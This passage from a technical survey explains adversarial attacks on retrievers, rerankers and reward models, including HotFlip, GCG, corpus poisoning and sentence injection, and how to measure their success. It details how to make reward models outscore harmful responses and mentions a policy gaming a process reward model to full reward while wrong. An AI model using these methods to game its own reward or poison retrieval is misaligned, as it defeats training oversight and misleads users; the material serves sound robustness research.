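This happens often. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolkit for testing chat models, checked 750,000 candidate texts from 3,000 GCG runs. The toolkit rejected 56.4% of them. An existing tool rejected only 54.7%, because it checked the attacker's text on its own and missed tokens that merge with the neighbouring prompt or template. This small difference affected 94% of the runs. Fixing this and related faults, such as misplaced spaces and wrong end-of-turn markers, raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models.

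A tester can't correct for such faults afterwards by subtracting a fixed amount. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports that splitting the same sentence into different tokens changes a language model's probabilities for the text that follows, and that the size of the effect varies greatly between sentences. The fault appears as a difference between the score during the search and the score of the saved text. Zhang and colleagues avoided it by converting every candidate to text and retokenising it before scoring.

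Truncation, the cutting of text that exceeds a length limit, can hide a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues shortened their adversarial responses and measured how the Llama reward model's score changed. At 1,792 tokens, the average reward was about 7, below the average of 17.5 for GPT-5's answers. At the full 2,048 tokens, it was above 30. A tester whose software dropped the last 256 tokens would have concluded that the attack failed. Truncation can also remove a sentence injected at the end of a long passage, leaving the score unchanged, so the attempt counts as a failure. If the software cuts from the front, it may remove the prompt instead.

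Missing prefixes and wrong chat markers usually affect ordinary text as well, so the model puts clean pairs in the wrong order or does worse on a benchmark than its developers reported. *AdversariaLLM* lists non-standard chat templates, wrong end-of-turn tokens and wrong length limits as common problems in publicly available model packages. Some templates also insert the current date, so the same response can get different scores on different days.

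### Checks before a full run

A tester can catch most of these faults with a handful of examples:

1. Print the complete input for one clean example in each role, as text and as tokens, and compare it with the format that the developers used in training.
2. Score a sample of clean pairs. If the model gets far fewer right than its published results suggest, look for a missing prefix or a wrong template.
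3. Make one edit and compare the inputs before and after. Only the part that the attacker may edit should differ.
4. Change several words at the very end of the longest text. If the score stays exactly the same, check for truncation.
5. Run a short attack, save the result as text, and score it again in a new session. Apart from rounding, the score should match the one from the search.
6. Store the full token sequence with every score, including the template, so that a later change in the date or the software is easy to find.

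## Fitting the objective and the search to each model's score

HotFlip proposes token swaps and keeps the ones that raise a score. To use it on a new model, a tester has to decide which quantity the search should raise and how to use that model to propose useful swaps. Both choices depend on how the model computes its score.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

A language model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The score $S$ is a smooth function of these embeddings. Suppose position $i$ holds token $a$, and the attacker wants to know what would happen if token $c$ took its place. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

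$$S_{\text{with }c}-S_{\text{with }a}\approx(e_c-e_a)\cdot g_i,\qquad g_i=\nabla_{e_i}S$$

Here $e_a$ and $e_c$ are the two embeddings, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at position $i$. The gradient gives the score's rate of change along each coordinate, so its dot product with $e_c-e_a$ estimates how much the whole swap changes the score.

One forward pass and one backward pass produce the gradients for every position. Multiplying the table of all embeddings by $g_i$ then gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this shortcut to attack a news topic classifier that read articles one character at a time. The shortcut saves much more computation when the attack swaps tokens instead of characters. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) gives the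 example of a 30-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, for which an exact search would have to score 975,000 single swaps at each step.

The estimate is rough because the score is rarely linear over a change as large as a swap. When Su and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of swaps with the true ranking, the gradient's top-ranked swap was the best one only 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time.

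HotFlip and GCG work in two stages. They use the gradient to shortlist possible swaps, then run the model on the resulting texts and keep the one with the best exact score. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a faster version of GCG that predicts the gradient instead of computing it and leaves the second stage unchanged. A mediocre gradient can be good enough because the exact scores determine which swap is kept.

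How much the gradient helps varies between models. Su and colleagues planted one adversarial passage among 10,000 ordinary ones and counted how often it reached the top 20. On the retriever ANCE, HotFlip, which uses the gradient to choose candidates, succeeded for 66% of queries, compared with 31% for a search that chose them at random. On Contriever the figures were 91% and 80%, and on a version of DPR both were about 2%. Random search is a useful control when moving HotFlip to a new model, because if it does as well as HotFlip, the gradient isn't contributing much.

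Su and colleagues also improved the search in the same experiments. HotFlip picks one position at random and takes all 150 candidates from there, so it can return to a position where it has already failed and retry the same candidates. The improved search instead took the five best candidates at each of the 30 positions, and moved on to the next five if none of them helped. This raised success on ANCE to 81%.

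### What the gradient passes through

In a retriever, the query affects the score only through its vector. Write $u=E(q)$ for the query's vector, $v=E(p)$ for the passage's vector, and $J_i$ for the matrix of derivatives of $v$ with respect to the embedding at position $i$. The chain rule gives

$$g_i=J_i^{\top}\,\nabla_v s$$

With the inner product, $\nabla_v s$ is simply $u$. With the cosine it is

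$$\nabla_v s=\frac{1}{\lVert v\rVert}\left(\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}-s\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}\right)$$

which turns the passage's vector towards the query without rewarding extra length. In both cases $u$ stays the same however the attacker edits the passage. The tester can compute it once and treat it as a fixed target.

Averaging the query vectors speeds up the search so much because this target is fixed. The shortcut also works for cosine similarity if the tester scales each query vector to length 1 before averaging.

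Li and colleagues also aimed HotFlip at the average vector of a group of passages rather than queries, for an attacker who can see part of the collection but not what people search for. On two versions of Contriever, adding adversarial passages equal to 0.01% of the collection put at least one of them in the top 20 for over 80% of queries. In the smaller of the two collections, which has 8,674 passages, 0.01% is about one passage. The attack had very little effect on DPR or on a newer retriever, Dragon+.

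A reranker has no $u$, so the best direction for an edit depends on both texts. An attack on 64 queries therefore needs 64 forward passes and 64 backward passes for each gradient, while a retriever needs one of each.

If the reranker answers "yes" or "no", the tester also has to choose between the probability of "yes" and the log-odds, $\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no})$. The log-odds is safer. When the two probabilities sum to 1 and "yes" has a probability of 0.0001, the gradient of the probability is about 10,000 times smaller than that of the log-odds. Rounding can then erase the differences between candidates.

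A reward model has no fixed target vector either. The chosen response doesn't change during the attack, so raising the reward of the rejected response by one point narrows the gap between their rewards by one point. For a single pair, the tester can simply maximise the rejected response's reward.

The choice of objective matters more when the attacker looks for one addition that works on many prompts. Let $\Delta$ be the altered response's reward minus the chosen response's reward. A search that maximises the average reward can succeed through large gains on a few prompts. Minimising $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ instead multiplies each prompt's gradient by $1-\sigma(\Delta)$. That factor is 0.88 where the altered response scores two points lower than the chosen one and 0.12 where it scores two points higher, so the search concentrates on the prompts where it hasn't yet succeeded.

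### A worked example

In a simple example, a network only averages its input's token embeddings, which have two coordinates each. The query's vector is $(1,0)$. The passage has two tokens, $a=(0,1)$ and $b=(0.6,0.8)$, so its vector is $(0.3,0.9)$ and its cosine with the query is 0.32.

The gradient of the cosine at the first position is about $(0.474,-0.158)$. The attacker considers replacing $a$ with $c=(0.8,-0.6)$, and the estimated gain is

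$$(c-a)\cdot g=(0.8,-1.6)\cdot(0.474,-0.158)\approx0.63$$

The new passage vector is $(0.7,0.1)$ and its cosine is 0.99, so the true gain is 0.67.

Suppose a reward model takes the same vectors and computes a linear reward with weights $(-0.5,1)$. Its gradient at the first position is $(-0.25,0.5)$. The estimate for the same swap is $-1$, which is exact because this reward is linear. The best candidate for this model is another token, $d=(-0.6,1.2)$, with an estimated gain of 0.25.

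| First token | Passage vector | Cosine with the query | Linear reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ (original) | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| $c$ | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.99 | −0.25 |
| $d$ | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 |

In this example, the same formula finds a good swap for each model, but each swap hurts the attack on the other model.

The example also shows how the estimate can go wrong. For a longer token, $(3,-1)$, the estimated gain in cosine is 1.74, but the cosine can rise by at most 0.68, to its maximum of 1. The inner product has no upper limit. It rises from 0.3 to 1.8, exactly as estimated, mostly because the new vector is longer.

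### From classifiers to search

Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted a classifier to mislabel text that people would still read correctly. Their search raised the classifier's loss on the right label while changing as few characters as possible. When they applied it to whole words and required each replacement to preserve the meaning, it succeeded on only 2% of the test sentences.

Zhong and colleagues adapted HotFlip to retrievers in 2023. They dropped the requirement to preserve meaning, since a planted passage in search doesn't need to meet it, and replaced the classifier's loss with the average inner product between the passage and a group of queries. They clustered similar queries and searched for one passage per cluster. Each search began with a random passage from the collection and could replace all 50 of its tokens.

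With ten passages, at least one ranked in Contriever's top 20 for 98% of new queries. The search can also keep part of the passage fixed. When Zhong and colleagues kept a false claim at the start of each passage and let HotFlip change only the tokens after it, ten passages still succeeded for 60% of queries.

Much of this success came from vector length. Li and colleagues found that adversarial passages for Contriever had vectors with an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. For Dragon+, which resisted the attack better, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65. Zhong and colleagues tested this by scoring passages with cosine similarity, which ignores length. The success rate of 50 adversarial passages on Contriever fell from 99.4% to zero, while the retriever's ordinary accuracy fell from 56.7% to 49.8%.

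HotFlip can still work against cosine retrievers. The passages appear to come from the original search for a high inner product, and each one had to match a group of queries. Zhong and colleagues point out that a vector can't point in the same direction as many different queries, so a passage aimed at a large group has to raise its score through the length of its vector. The vector of a passage aimed at one query can point in that query's direction. Tamber and colleagues attacked one query at a time on a cosine retriever, and HotFlip succeeded in every case after about 16 edits on average. A tester who moves the attack from an inner-product retriever to a cosine one should therefore aim at single queries or very similar ones.

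The attack did less well on ColBERT, a retriever that keeps a separate vector for every token. ColBERT finds the best match in the passage for each query token and adds up these similarities. With 50 adversarial passages of 50 tokens each, the attack succeeded for 11.5% of queries. Lengthening the passages to 250 tokens raised this to 20.1%. On an ordinary version of Contriever trained on the same data as ColBERT, going from 50 to 100 tokens made almost no difference. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a score built from many vectors changes less when one token changes. Swapping a token can help only if the new token, or its effect on neighbouring vectors, creates a better match for some query token. Longer passages give the search more chances to match different query tokens.

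In *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022) adapted HotFlip to a reranker. They put placeholder tokens at the start of a document, computed the gradient through the query and document together, and replaced the placeholders with the tokens that raised the score most. They ran a separate search for each query-document pair. In lists of 100 short passages, adding three tokens moved passages from below 50th place into the top three on average.

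About half of the added tokens were words from the query, so the gradient search partly reproduced keyword injection. Others are harder to explain, such as the words for natural disasters that kept appearing for unrelated queries. Wang and colleagues also searched for a single set of tokens that would work for every query, by averaging the score over all of them, but this worked less well than searching separately for each query.

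### GCG on a reward model

GCG normally makes a chatbot's target reply more probable. A reward model doesn't write replies, so GCG needs a different objective.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used the squared error between the reward and a target value:

$$L=(r(x,y)-r^{*})^{2}$$

If $r^{*}$ is higher than any reward the search can reach, minimising $L$ ranks candidates in the same order as maximising the reward. If $r^{*}$ is too low, the search stops at the target and rejects texts that score higher. A very low target makes the search favour the lowest-scoring responses.

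Christian and colleagues also had to change the search. For responses of two to five tokens, the original GCG tended to return to texts it had already tried, so they added modifications from a later version, Faster-GCG, which helped prevent this. They ran the search on a reward model with 2 billion parameters, using prompts that asked for the best, greatest or worst thing ever.

Many of the highest-scoring responses were ungrammatical and contained emoji. Responses that stressed the question's subjectivity scored well for both "best" and "worst", especially "worst". Code fragments got some of the lowest scores. The name of a religious group also appeared among the lowest-scoring answers to both "greatest" and "worst". Christian and colleagues think that training a model to avoid harmful text may teach it to avoid mentioning such groups at all.

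The highest reward for a response to the "best thing" prompt was 9.68. This alone doesn't show a ranking error, since an excellent answer might score higher. To test for an error, the tester would have to score a sensible answer to the same prompt and count a success only if the search result beats it.

For one-token responses, a tester can also check the gradient's shortlist against the tokens' actual scores. Christian and colleagues scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a complete response (about 256,000 tokens for models based on Gemma). Running HotFlip on the same prompt would show whether its shortlist contains the best token. If it often doesn't, the tester should use a longer shortlist before drawing conclusions from a failed attack on longer responses.

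### A gradient attack on process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues used gradients differently in their attack on process reward models. Instead of swapping one token for another, they gave each added position a probability for every token in the vocabulary and fed the model a mixture of embeddings. This makes the whole search continuous, so an ordinary optimiser can adjust all the positions at once. The objective was

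$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(q,\tau)\in B}R(q,\tau\oplus \mathbf e)-\lambda\,\Omega(\mathbf e),\qquad \Omega(\mathbf e)=-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{t}p_{j,t}\log p_{j,t}$$

The first term is the average reward over a batch $B$ of flawed solutions $\tau$ to questions $q$, with the tokens $\mathbf e$ added. The second penalizes entropy, which is high when the probability at a position is spread over many tokens. The weight $\lambda$ grew during the search until nearly all the probability at each position was on one token.

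The table shows the best average reward on the eight solutions used in the search.

| Model | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |

The successful tokens on Skywork-1.5B were mostly connecting words from mathematical arguments and formatting marks. The entropy penalty also mattered. Without it, Tiwari and colleagues substantially raised this model's reward with a single vector that didn't have to match any token, but a single real token achieved little. A tester who reports only the result for the vector would overestimate what someone could do with text.

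Tiwari and colleagues think the attack failed on Qwen because its reward is the lowest step score, so that raising one step pushes others down. Part of this follows from taking a minimum. If three steps score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, raising the second to 0.8 lifts the reward only to 0.3. The gradient also comes entirely from the lowest step, so the search can't use it to detect that a change is lowering another step until that step becomes the lowest.

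But the attack failed on Skywork-7B, which uses the last step's score, so something other than the minimum can stop it. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that larger models may resist the attack better, which could also help Qwen-7B. The evidence on size is mixed, though. In Tamber and colleagues' tests of another Skywork family, which scores whole responses, the model with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion.

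The explanation also fits the one-token results poorly. The minimum could keep the reward from rising, but it doesn't explain why even the best single token found cut Qwen's reward from 0.658 to 0.355. A simpler explanation is that Qwen gives lower rewards when anything is placed between the question and the solution, which is where its added tokens had to go.

A second measurement supports this. Tiwari and colleagues computed the volume under the reward surface around each token sequence, which is larger when nearby sequences also earn high rewards. On Qwen, the volume around random tokens fell from 1.42 with one token to 0.42 with 100, while the volume around 100 optimised tokens was 1.57. If volumes at different lengths are comparable, the search found much better tokens than random selection did, but its gains may have been too small to offset the damage from inserting tokens there.

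The search may also have been too weak. Each result comes from eight solutions and one random seed, and the continuous search doesn't reject changes that lower the exact reward. In a separate experiment, a policy trained on Qwen's reward raised it to 1.0 while getting every answer wrong. That policy could leave out the flawed steps, which added tokens can't do, but its success shows that taking the minimum doesn't always protect a reward.

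Several of these explanations are cheap to test. The tester can save every step's score and compute both the last score and the minimum from the same run. Random tokens in the same position would show how much damage the insertion does by itself. The tester can also give the search a smoother objective:

$$R_{\beta}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{-\beta r_i}$$

For large $\beta$ this is close to the lowest step score $r_i$, but every step contributes to its gradient. The true minimum should still be the measure of whether the attack succeeded. If searching with this smoother objective raises the true minimum, the original attack failed because its search was weak.

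### Searches without gradients

Character edits and MLM swaps need only the model's scores. The attack generates candidates at random or with a masked language model, then uses the scores to choose which versions to keep, as in the second stage of HotFlip.

The simplest search is a greedy one, which keeps only the best version after each edit and so can miss a better sequence of edits. Suppose one edit raises the score by 0.3 but allows no further gain, while another raises it by 0.2 and makes a further gain of 0.4 possible. A greedy search picks the first edit and gains only 0.3. A beam search keeps several versions, so it can build on the second edit and gain 0.6.

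At each step, Tamber and colleagues kept 16 versions of the text and tried 16 edits on each. Up to eight of the 16 versions kept could come from the previous step, so a good version wasn't lost when all its edits made it worse. Beam search also works with gradients. In the original experiments on news articles, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that it caused misclassifications more often than greedy search, especially when they required high confidence in the wrong label.

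Tamber and colleagues used the same beam search for all three kinds of edit, so their results can be compared directly. The table shows the average number of edits needed on models without adversarial training, with each failed search counted as 512 edits.

| Kind of edit | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character and word edits | 62.7 | 122 | 97.9 |
| HotFlip | 16.2 | 61.8 | 93.8 |
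| MLM swaps | 33.9 | 87.6 | 48.6 |

All nine combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time. HotFlip was fastest on the retriever and reranker, but on the reward model MLM swaps needed only about half as many edits. Failed searches explain only part of this gap, since excluding them still leaves averages of about 73 edits for HotFlip and 45 for MLM swaps. Carrying over only HotFlip from the retriever and reranker would therefore have overstated how hard the reward model was to attack.

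MLM swaps may have done so well there partly because the reward model penalises garbled text, which would cancel some of HotFlip's gains. The swaps may also have made some responses better. In one printed example, the rejected response complied with a harmful request, and the attack turned its final lines into a warning and a partial refusal. That text at least partly deserves a higher reward. Similarly, in search, a passage about trees had become partly about coffee by the time it ranked first for a question about caffeine.

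Readable attacks therefore need a human check that garbled ones mostly don't. The tester should show people a sample of the altered texts alongside the originals and the better texts, all unlabeled, and discard pairs in which the better text is no longer clearly better.

With full access to the model, HotFlip or GCG is the natural first choice for finding the worst case, particularly on retrievers. MLM swaps are better when the tester can see only scores, or when the real adversary writes fluent text. A language model in training is a fluent adversary, because it rarely produces text to which it assigns very low probability. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) makes this point about chat models that act as judges by comparing the perplexity (how unexpected a text is to a language model) of short GCG attacks and of tokens sampled from a model's own predictions. The GCG tokens had perplexities between a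 million and a hundred million, while the sampled tokens stayed between 1 and 100. Both could change a judge's verdict, but a policy in training is far more likely to produce the sampled ones.

Character edits were the slowest of the three on every model, and they leave the text barely legible. But they need neither gradients nor a second language model, and because they work directly on the text, the same code runs on any model, whatever its vocabulary. They are therefore a good first test of the scoring and the beam search, before spending time on gradients.

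## Defining success, setting the budget and comparing results across roles

An attack's success rate depends on the model, the success criterion and the search budget. Tamber and colleagues attacked one retriever with the same kind of edits at two search budgets, and succeeded on 9% of passages with the smaller budget and 78% with the larger. Anyone comparing a retriever with a reward model therefore has to settle the criterion and the budget first.

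*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for meaningfully comparing the success rates of jailbreak attacks. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each rate must measure its own quantity accurately. Tests of scoring models can violate either condition.

### The criteria in each role

Tamber and colleagues used these criteria:

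| Attack | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character edits, HotFlip, MLM swaps | An edited irrelevant passage ranks first among 8.8 million | An edited irrelevant passage ranks first among 100 | An edited rejected response outscores the one chosen response |
| Sentence injection | A relevant passage scores higher with the added sentence | A relevant passage scores higher with the added sentence | The chosen response scores higher with the added sentence |
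| Query injection | An irrelevant passage with the query added ranks first among 8.8 million | An irrelevant passage with the query added ranks first among 100 | Not run |

The search texts came from the 2019 and 2020 test sets of TREC, a long-running programme of search evaluations. According to *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021), assessors graded passages from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing the exact answer). The two sets have 43 and 54 queries. Tamber and colleagues edited three grade-0 passages per query, 291 in all. For sentence injection, they used every grade-3 passage and tried 100 different sentences with each of two insertion methods, one simple and one in which a language model worked the sentence into the text.

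The responses came from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which most prompts have one chosen and three rejected responses. Tamber and colleagues removed every prompt for which any model they evaluated already scored a rejected response above the chosen one. They then sampled 100 of the remaining prompts, which gave them 300 rejected responses to edit.

Without this filter, some rejected responses would count as successful attacks before any edits. But the filter also leaves the easier prompts. The reward model without adversarial training scores about 65% on RewardBench 2, so it alone probably removed around a third of the prompts. The sample also depends on which models are compared, because adding a weak model removes more prompts. A tester needs the same 100 prompts to compare a new model with the published figures.

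The difference between competing with 8.8 million passages and competing with 100 matters less than it seems. The highest-scoring of the 8.8 million passages would also be in the retriever's own top 100, so cutting the corpus down to that list wouldn't change the retriever's test. The reranker's 100 passages also come from the retriever, and they may not include a passage that the reranker would have scored higher, which could make its test slightly easier. The larger difference is that an edited passage has to beat the highest-scoring of many passages, whereas an edited response has to beat a single text that the reward model did not select.

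In sentence injection, any rise in score counts as a success, so the attack would succeed about half the time on a model whose score moved up or down at random. A success rate below 50% therefore means the model usually lowers the score, as it should.

### Results without adversarial training

The table gives the success rates that Tamber and colleagues found before any adversarial training, with the average edit counts from earlier in brackets. These edit counts are upper limits because they measure search steps, and each step adds at most one edit.

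| Attack | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character and word edits | 99.7% (62.7) | 94.2% (122) | 93.3% (97.9) |
| HotFlip | 100% (16.2) | 97.9% (61.8) | 95.3% (93.8) |
| MLM swaps | 100% (33.9) | 93.8% (87.6) | 99.3% (48.6) |
| Sentence injection | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.33% |
| Query injection | 4.31% | 3.08% | not run |

Only one of the 873 searches against the retriever failed, compared with 41 of 873 against the reranker and 36 of 900 against the reward model. When nearly every search succeeds, the number of steps is more informative than the success rate. By that measure, the retriever was the easiest target for all three attacks. The hardest was the reranker for character edits and MLM swaps, but the reward model for HotFlip.

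Some differences in success rate are too small to interpret. Because every three passages share a query, the 291 passages provide less information than 291 independent tests. If they provided only as much information as 97 independent tests, the reranker's 94.2% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, and the reward model's 93.3% is well within that. A tester can get a realistic margin by resampling whole queries instead of single passages.

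The injection rates aren't comparable with the search rates above them. A search counts as one success if any of up to 131,072 candidate texts works, while every injected text counts separately. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mismatch in a published comparison of jailbreaks. It reported an 89% success rate for a new method and 31% for GCG, but the new method drew 392 responses per prompt and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while GCG got one response. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 succeeds with a probability of

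$$1-(1-0.01)^{392}\approx0.98$$

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful prompts to one Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its responses more random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had a success rate of 88% on the same model, although with a slightly different judge.

By the same arithmetic, if tries were independent, a sentence injection that works 2.33% of the time would work at least once in 100 tries for about 90% of responses. The tries probably aren't independent, because some responses are likely to be much more vulnerable than others. A tester who saves every result can count the responses for which at least one sentence worked and report that number beside the average success rate.

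### Why these results do not rank the roles

The models that Tamber and colleagues tested differ in model family and size as well as role, and any of these could explain the differences in the table. The table therefore isn't enough to conclude that retrievers are the least robust kind of scoring model. The retriever's BERT-base has 110 million parameters, the reranker's Qwen3-0.6B has 600 million and the reward model's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has 3 billion.

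The training data also differ, since the retriever and reranker were trained on the same search datasets and the reward model on human and AI preferences. So does the length of the attacked texts. Fifty swaps can replace much of a search passage, which is usually a paragraph, but may leave most of a long chatbot response unchanged. Reporting the share of tokens changed, as well as the number of edits, would show this difference.

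### One reward model in three sizes

Tamber and colleagues also attacked three reward models that differ mainly in size. The models are built on Llama, have 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and belong to the family described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). That family was trained on 26 million preference pairs, far more than most open reward models use. The table shows the attack results beside the models' RewardBench 2 scores.

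| Size | RewardBench 2 | Character and word edits | HotFlip | MLM swaps | Sentence injection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | 64.3 | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) | 0.46% |
| 3B | 74.7 | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) | 0.56% |
| 8B | 84.1 | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) | 2.01% |

Accuracy rises steadily with model size, but robustness doesn't. HotFlip needed fewer steps on the 8B model than on the 1B model. Sentence injection succeeded more than four times as often on the 8B model, although successes were still rare.

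The 3B model was the most robust, but with one model per size, the test can't show that 3 billion parameters is a particularly good size. The 8B model also comes from an older Llama generation than the other two, so size isn't the only difference. But the general finding that larger models aren't always more robust agrees with work on other kinds of models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports that, across several classification tasks, size doesn't consistently improve robustness without explicit safety training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which studies language models that grade answers to reasoning problems, suggests that mid-sized judges may combine accuracy and robustness better than larger ones.

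Tamber and colleagues built their own reward model on the same Llama model as the Skywork model in the 3B row. Character edits succeeded on 93.3% of responses with their model and 57.3% with the Skywork model. The average number of steps was 98 with their model and 347 with the Skywork model. The two models have the same role, starting model and size but different training data, yet they differ more than any two roles in the earlier table. A tester who had picked the Skywork model to represent reward models would have concluded that reward models are far more robust than rerankers, instead of about equally robust.

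### Separating role from model

A tester can partly separate these causes using published models. Zhang and colleagues released the Qwen3 retriever and reranker in three sizes, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues built Skywork reward models on Qwen3 in the same sizes. This gives the tester nine models from one family. The tester could rule out size as the explanation if the reward model were the hardest to attack at all three sizes. If the order changed with size, the tester could not report a general ranking of roles.

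The training methods would still differ. Zhang and colleagues trained their retriever partly on synthetic data and used model merging, which combines the weights of several trained versions. The Skywork models were trained on a separate, very large preference dataset. The comparison of the two 3B reward models suggests such differences can matter a great deal.

It would be cleaner to train all three models from the same Qwen3-0.6B checkpoint. Tamber and colleagues already have the reranker, so this would only require training a retriever on the same search data and a reward model with the same linear scoring layer on preferences. Comparing the retriever with the reranker would show the effect of processing the query and passage separately or together. Comparing the reranker with the reward model, which have the same structure, would show the effect of learning from preferences instead of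 relevance judgments.

The success criterion also has to be the same across roles. One option is to give each search query one grade-3 passage and three grade-0 passages, matching the format of RewardBench 2. The tester would keep only the queries and prompts that all the models get right, and count an attack as successful in any role when an edited bad text outscores the good one. The budget and the masked language model that proposes swaps would stay the same throughout.

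The initial score gap between good and bad texts may still differ between roles. Suppose a reward model usually separates them by three standard deviations of its scores, and a reranker by only one. Attacks on the reward model then have to change the score more. Comparing only pairs that start equally far apart would show whether the reward model's scores are also harder to move. But the tester should report the result for all pairs first, since a wide gap between good and bad texts is a real defence.

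The tester should train each model several times with different random seeds. If two rerankers trained the same way differ as much as a reranker and a reward model do, the role has no clear effect.

### How much searching is enough

Tamber and colleagues also ran a smaller beam search, which kept 8 versions of each text and tried 8 edits on each for up to 128 steps. That gives $8\times8\times128=8{,}192$ candidates, a sixteenth of the $16\times16\times512=131{,}072$ in the main experiments. They compared the two budgets by using character and word edits against two retrievers:

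| Search | Retriever without adversarial training | Retriever trained against these edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 8,192 candidates | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| Up to 131,072 candidates | 99.66% | 78.01% |

After adversarial training, 27 of the 291 passages still reached first place with the smaller search, and 227 did with the larger one. The training did help, because the attack needed about four times as many steps on average, but the smaller search made the model look nearly immune.

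The right budget depends on the adversary. Someone who publishes web pages and waits for a search engine to index them may get only a few dozen tries, while a chatbot in training gets many more. In Tamber and colleagues' RLHF experiments, each update used 512 scored responses and a run lasted roughly 640 updates, for a total of about 330,000 scores. The adversary could therefore be much weaker or much stronger than the one tested, and a success rate measured at a single budget covers only one case.

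If a tester records the step at which each search first succeeds, one run of 512 steps also gives the success rate for every shorter limit, as long as the beam size stays the same. The success rate for a limit of $t$ steps is $F(t)$, the share of texts on which the attack has succeeded by step $t$. Changing the number of versions or edits requires a new run, which can take a lot of compute. Running HotFlip against one 3B reward model took about 24 hours on an H100, a high-end data-centre GPU.

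The average number of steps also depends on the limit, because failed searches appear to be counted as 512 steps. Tamber and colleagues write that they logged failures this way, but the caption of their results table describes the averages as covering successful attacks. For a reranker with especially strong adversarial training, character edits succeeded on 30.2% of passages with an average of 450 steps. If failures count as 512, successful searches took about 307 steps on average. This is more plausible than a success-only average of 450, which would mean that a typical successful search ended just before the limit.

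With failures included, the average is

$$\bar T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(T_i,512)=\sum_{t=0}^{511}\bigl(1-F(t)\bigr)$$

where $T_i$ is the step at which the attack on text $i$ would succeed. Raising the limit to 1,024 would raise this average on any model with failures, even though the model hadn't changed. For the reranker without adversarial training, leaving out the failures lowers the average from 122 to 98 steps for character edits and from 88 to 60 for MLM swaps. The median avoids the problem when more than half of the searches succeed, because it is the same whether a failure counts as 512 steps or 5,000.

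A single example can mislead when it uses a larger edit budget than the main experiments. In one published attack on a reward model, a harmful response outscored a refusal after 4,295 character and word edits. The main experiments allowed only 512 edits, one per step, so the same attack would have counted as a failure there.

### When the higher score is correct

All of these rates are valid only if the bad text is still worse after the edits. That is not always true of MLM swaps, which in one case turned the end of a harmful response into a warning. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues paired one response that refuses with three that comply, so an edit that turns a compliant response into a refusal moves it towards the one the benchmark counts as better. Safety prompts make up about a quarter of the benchmark's prompts with one chosen response.

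Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how such mistakes affect a success rate. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate. On average, the observed rate is

$$A=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

TPR is the share of real successes that the test counts, and FPR is the share of other attempts that it counts by mistake. For scoring models, TPR is 1 because every real ranking error meets the criterion. The problem is FPR, because the test also counts every attempt whose edits improved the text enough to deserve the higher score.

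Suppose attacks on a reranker and a reward model both have a true success rate of 60%, but attempts where the edit fixes the text are also counted as successes. If this happens in 5% of the remaining attempts on the reranker and 40% of those on the reward model, the observed success rates are 62% and 76%, so the reward model looks weaker even though the two are equally robust.

The roles probably differ in this way. An irrelevant passage would need to change a lot before it deserved first place. The edited passage about trees that ended up mentioning coffee might earn a grade of 1 for a question about caffeine, but ranking it above a passage that answers the question would still be wrong. A rejected response may be only slightly worse than the chosen one, so a few good edits could reverse the correct order.

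Evidence from text classifiers suggests that readable edits often change the correct label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge reviews as positive or negative, some of them altered by nine word-replacement attacks. People gave the original label to 88.8% of the unaltered reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones. For two of the three attacks that used masked language models, the figure was 55.4%, barely better than guessing. The problem may be smaller for scoring models, since one word can reverse the sentiment of a review but rarely makes a passage answer a question.

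Ruling out edits that change a text's meaning or break its grammar can greatly reduce an attack's success. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), a synonym attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% under stricter limits on such edits.

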